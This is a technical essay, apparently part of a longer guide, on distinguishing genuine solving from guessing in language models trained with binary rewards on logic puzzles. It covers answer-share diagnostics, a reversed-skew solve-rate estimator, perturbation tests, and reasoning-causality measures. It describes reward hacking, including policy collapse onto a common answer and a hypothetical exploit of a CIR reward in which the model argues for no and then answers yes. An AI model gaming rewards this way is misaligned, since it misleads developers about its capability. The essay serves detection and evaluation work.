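The pair reward needs no estimate of the baseline, as long as both puzzles in a pair share the cue. No published training run appears to have tested the pair, rescaled or rarity-weighted rewards on logic puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles come in matched pairs with the same facts, length and number of rules, but the model earns its reward on each puzzle separately.

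## Telling solving from guessing in a trained model

A policy that guesses can earn the same average reward as one that solves, as happens at the break-even solve rates described earlier for skewed generators. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem on puzzles with several valid answers, where a policy that always gives the same valid answer scores as well as one that spreads its responses over all of them. The developer therefore has to look at the answers as well as the reward.

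### Watching the answers during training

The basic plot compares how often the policy gives each answer with how often that answer is correct, separately for each difficulty level. Pooling the levels can hide guessing. In the earlier example, yes is correct for 80% of the easy puzzles and 20% of the hard ones. A policy that answers yes to every easy puzzle and no to every hard one gives each answer half the time overall, which matches the true shares. Plotting the levels separately shows the mismatch, because the policy answers yes 100% of the time instead of 80% on easy puzzles, and 0% instead of 20% on hard ones.

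On a very skewed generator, even this gap is small. If a share $c$ of the answers is yes, and the policy solves a share $s$ of the puzzles and otherwise says yes, it says yes too often by

$$(1-c)(1-s)$$

At $c = 0.95$, a policy that solves nothing is off by only five percentage points, and one that says yes at random 95% of the time isn't off at all. It helps to split the puzzles by their correct answer too, because a guesser says yes just as often when the answer is no. This function does both:

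```python
from collections import Counter

def answer_shares(rollouts):
    cells = Counter((r["level"], r["correct"], r["given"]) for r in rollouts)
    totals = Counter((r["level"], r["correct"]) for r in rollouts)
    return {cell: n / totals[cell[:2]] for cell, n in cells.items()}
```

Unreadable answers should count as a separate value of `given`, so that a model learning the answer format isn't mistaken for one learning to solve the puzzles.

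When a policy collapses onto yes, its accuracy climbs towards 100% on yes puzzles and falls towards 0% on no puzzles. Overall accuracy rises to $c$ and then stays flat. The rollouts in each group also start to agree. With eight rollouts per puzzle, as in Reasoning Gym's sample configuration, a policy that answers yes with probability 0.8 regardless of the puzzle gives eight identical answers 17% of the time. This rises to 66% at a probability of 0.95 and 92% at 0.99. Rollouts also agree when a model learns to solve the puzzles, but then they are correct on both yes and no puzzles, whereas after a collapse every rollout is wrong in nearly every group on a no puzzle.

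Automatic thresholds can fail to detect guessing. As with the toy circuit, a constant guess can pass a curriculum's 70% success threshold, and it stays far above the 10% failure threshold in the sample configuration.

A training run may also supply too few puzzles of one type for a clear plot. The sample configuration draws 32 puzzles per step from ten equally weighted generators, so the isomorphic strings generator supplies about three per step. If half of its answers are True, collecting 100 puzzles with each answer takes around 60 of the run's 500 steps. A fixed monitoring set with a few hundred puzzles per answer gives a clear reading at every evaluation.

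Response length is also worth plotting, since a guess needs no working. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a placeholder copied from its prompt. But a fall in length doesn't prove that the model is guessing, because it may have learned to solve the puzzles without writing out the steps. The sample configuration also includes a reward for length, which makes changes in length harder to interpret.

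A change in response length is easier to interpret after reading some of the responses. The sample configuration sends no validation responses to its dashboard, so a developer who copies it will see only curves unless they change that setting.

### Reversing the skew

After training, the developer can test the model on puzzles that are skewed the other way. Suppose it solves half the puzzles and otherwise says yes. When 80% of the answers are yes, it scores

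$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 90\%$$

When only 20% of the answers are yes, a model that solves half the puzzles and guesses yes on the rest scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 60\%$. A model that solved 90% of the puzzles would score at least 90% on both sets.

The two scores together give the solve rate. With a solve rate of $s$ and yes as the fallback answer, the accuracies are

$$A_1 = s + (1-s)\,c, \qquad A_2 = s + (1-s)(1-c)$$

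Their sum is $2s + (1-s) = 1 + s$, so

$$s = A_1 + A_2 - 1$$

In the example, this gives $0.9 + 0.6 - 1 = 0.5$. The developer doesn't need to know which answer the model falls back on, because swapping yes and no only swaps the two accuracies.

The model answers one puzzle at a time, so the skew of the test set can't affect its answers. The sum $A_1 + A_2$ therefore equals the accuracy on yes puzzles plus the accuracy on no puzzles, and the estimator is the same corrected score as in the table of citation-chain results. The estimate needs only one test set, with enough puzzles of each answer. With 500 of each, the standard error for the example model is about 2.2 percentage points.

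The next table shows an invented model before and after training on a generator where 80% of the answers are yes:

| | Yes puzzles | No puzzles | Score at 80% yes | Score at 20% yes | Estimated solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.40 |
| After | 98% | 45% | 87.4% | 55.6% | 0.43 |

On puzzles from the training generator, accuracy rises by more than 17 points, but the solve rate hardly changes.

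The estimator assumes that the model has one fixed fallback answer and solves yes and no puzzles equally often. It works just as well if the model instead guesses at random with any fixed bias, because the accuracies of those guesses on yes and no puzzles still add up to 1. Unequal solve rates matter more. A model that falls back on yes gets every yes puzzle right whether it solves it or not, so the estimate equals its solve rate on no puzzles. For the same reason, the path-finding model from the section on measurement gets an estimate of 0.70.

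Like Cohen's kappa, the estimator gives a misleading result when the fallback depends on a cue. The policy that guesses from the difficulty again gets 0.6, and the developer again has to score easy and hard puzzles separately to bring this down to 0.

For a task with $k$ possible answers, let $A_a$ be the accuracy on puzzles whose correct answer is $a$. The fallback's accuracies again add up to 1, so the same reasoning gives

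$$s = \frac{\sum_a A_a - 1}{k-1}$$

This works for tasks like Reasoning Gym's detector puzzle, which has three possible answers. It is less practical for knights and knaves with eight people, because the developer would need enough puzzles for each of the 256 possible answers.

The reversed set should come from the same generator settings as the original. Lowering the edge density of a random graph produces more puzzles whose answer is no, but it also changes the puzzles in other ways. Discarding some of the yes puzzles at random avoids this.

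### Changing a puzzle so that its answer changes

Xie and colleagues designed a test to detect whether models memorise knights-and-knaves puzzles, and it also detects guessing. Their program replaces one person's statement in a puzzle, or a single claim within that statement. It keeps the new puzzle only if it has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original. The two puzzles look alike and are about equally hard, so a model that solved the first should usually solve the second.

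Their memorisation score is the model's accuracy multiplied by the share of its solved puzzles that it gets wrong after the change:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{right before} - \text{right both before and after}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

A guesser that always gives answer $a$ has accuracy $P(a)$, the share of puzzles for which $a$ is correct. Since the change always produces a different solution, the guesser is wrong on the changed version of every puzzle it got right. Its memorisation score is therefore also $P(a)$. The test detects the guesser but classifies it as a memoriser, although it may never have seen the puzzles before.

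The table shows scores on yes/no puzzles where 80% of the original answers are yes and each change to a puzzle reverses its answer. We assume that a memoriser repeats the stored answer and that a solver solves both versions of a puzzle or neither.

| Behaviour | Right before | Right both times | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 80% | 0% | 0.80 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
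| Repeats memorised answers | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Solves half, otherwise says yes | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Solves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The Accurate Differentiation Rate from the satisfiability section is the share of these puzzles that the model gets right both times. It is the more useful column for detecting guessing.

The developer can separate guessing from memorising by repeating the test on puzzles the model didn't train on. A model that memorised answers should score lower, because it has none stored for these puzzles, while a model that always guesses the same answer should score the same as before.

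Xie and colleagues class guessing as not solving, and they warn that a low memorisation score indicates reasoning only if accuracy is high. The name "memorisation score" is mostly justified on their own puzzles. After supervised training on 1,000 eight-person puzzles, models had scores of around 50% on those same puzzles, where a uniform guess is right 0.4% of the time. On a skewed yes/no task, however, guessing produces both high accuracy and a high memorisation score.

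The score can also rise while a model gets better at reasoning. If accuracy on the training puzzles goes from 40% to 90%, and the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after the change drops from 80% to 50%, the score still rises from 0.32 to 0.45. Something like this happened in the study, where the models' scores rose during training, but so did the share of solved puzzles they could still solve after the change.

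Another variant keeps the logic but swaps the words "knight" and "knave", so that knaves tell the truth and knights lie. The trained models' accuracy fell to nearly zero, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score on its training puzzles was about 80%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models answer as if knights were still truthful, despite the new definition.

Guessing doesn't explain a result this low on small puzzles, since a uniform guess on a three-person puzzle would still be right 12.5% of the time. A model that repeats the old answer would always be wrong, because every role has a new name. A perfect reasoner who still believes that knights are truthful would also always be wrong, because it would reject the correct answer, in which everyone labelled a knight makes a false statement. The 80% could therefore come from memorised answers or from sound reasoning with the wrong definition,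 so replacing a statement is the better test.

### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

A model can solve puzzles without writing out its reasoning. Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, and it then solved 52% of new ones. So a response with empty or irrelevant reasoning isn't necessarily a guess.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, from April 2026, offers two measures of how the written reasoning relates to the answer. The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives the same final answer as before. They then compare this with the probability after the full reasoning:

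$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k,\, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. A CIR near 0 means the model's answer was fixed before it started writing.

The other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the text and have GPT-4o-mini follow the reasoning twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

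The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, using 20,000 puzzles for each. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. They also trained models to answer directly, without reasoning first. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models did about five percentage points better on average than the models trained with reasoning. Where either measure ended high, the models trained with reasoning did 18 points better.

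The decline had exceptions. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. In Reasoning Gym, CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

None of this is direct evidence about guessing on yes/no puzzles, because the researchers favoured tasks with many possible answers over binary ones. Their list doesn't include ransom note, isomorphic strings or knights and knaves. Most of the 40 tasks have answers that are very hard to guess, such as a rotated matrix, so a model that does well on them with a CIR near 0 has probably worked out the answer internally.

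A few of the tasks have answers that cluster. One asks how many ones there are in the binary form of a number. If the program draws numbers evenly from the library's easy range, which goes up to $2^{31}-1$, always answering 15 is right 14% of the time. Another appears to ask for one of two to five candidate numbers. If each count of candidates were equally common, picking at random would score about 32%. The researchers singled out the bit-counting task as one of eight with both measures close to 0, so it would be worth comparing the model's answers with the constant guess of 15.

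CIR has a lower maximum on yes/no puzzles. Measured in bits, it is close to 1 if the probability of the final answer goes from nearly 0 to 1 in the last sentence. If that probability starts at 50%, CIR is only about 0.31, and if the model starts out 80% sure of the correct answer, it is about 0.11. A model that reasons its way to the common answer can therefore fall below the study's cutoff of 0.15.

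CIR can't identify guessing by itself, either. The table compares four policies on balanced yes/no puzzles, assuming that those which decide in writing do so in the last sentence:

| Behaviour | Estimated solve rate | CIR |
|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin in the last sentence | 0 | about 0.31 |
| Solves the puzzle internally | 1 | 0 |
| Solves the puzzle in writing | 1 | about 0.31 |

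The solve rate distinguishes guessing from solving, while CIR shows whether the written text made any difference.

The researchers found two remedies for reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. One is to train the model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. For the eight weak tasks, they used reasoning written by o3-mini, without the final answers. With no examples, accuracy levelled off at about 30% and CIR at 0.05. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65, and runs with more examples ended at roughly 50–63% accuracy. This might also reduce guessing, since a model that starts with better attempts can earn more reward by trying to solve the puzzles.

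The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward. In the study, this raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. The researchers worried that a model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, so they also scored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed. The gains remained.

The CIR reward might be easier to exploit on yes/no puzzles. A policy could argue for no until the last sentence and then say yes, earning nearly the maximum CIR without solving anything. If $c = 0.8$ and CIR is measured in bits and weighted equally with correctness, this policy would average a reward of about 1.8, while a solver that starts from even odds would earn at most about 1.3. The study doesn't report this behaviour, but developers who use the reward on yes/no puzzles should check for it.

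### Rereading Reasoning Gym's transfer gains

The same questions apply to gains on tasks that a model didn't train on. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Reasoning Gym's logic tasks and found that its score on graph tasks rose from 19.81% to 28.86%. They take this as a sign that logic and graph problems share underlying reasoning mechanisms. That may be right, but some of the graph tasks are easy to guess. These are the five that the paper's list of settings groups together:

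| Task | Form of the answer | What a guess could score |
|---|---|---|
| Course schedule | True or False | At least 50% |
| Shortest path | A list of moves, or "infeasible" | The share of grids with no route |
| Largest island | A small whole number | The share of the most common size |
| Family relationships | A word such as "mother" | The share of the most common relation |
| Quantum lock | A sequence of button presses | Probably close to 0 |

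If the graph score is an equally weighted average of these five tasks, going from 0% to 50% on course schedule would add ten points, slightly more than the total gain of 9.05. An untrained model could score far below 50% on a True/False task if it often failed to put its answer in the required format, and training on logic puzzles could fix that without improving its reasoning about graphs. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in training reward to the model learning the format.

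This is only a possible explanation because the paper reports just the category average. A fair report would give each task's scores before and after training next to its guessing baseline, along with the share of unreadable responses and the number of test problems. For tasks with few possible answers, it would also give the accuracy for each correct answer separately. Stojanovski and colleagues already publish scores for each task when they compare untrained models, so they could do the same here. Training a model on only the format reward would show how much of the gain comes from formatting.

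Other results in the paper are much harder to explain by guessing. After training on algorithmic tasks, the same model's geometry score rose from 0.83% to 23.17%. Better formatting could account for some of this gain, but many geometry answers are coordinates or angles, which a model is very unlikely to guess correctly. Training on the library's mathematics tasks also raised the model's score on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%, with a standard error of less than 0.7 points on each score. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, was half a point, which is within the margin of error.
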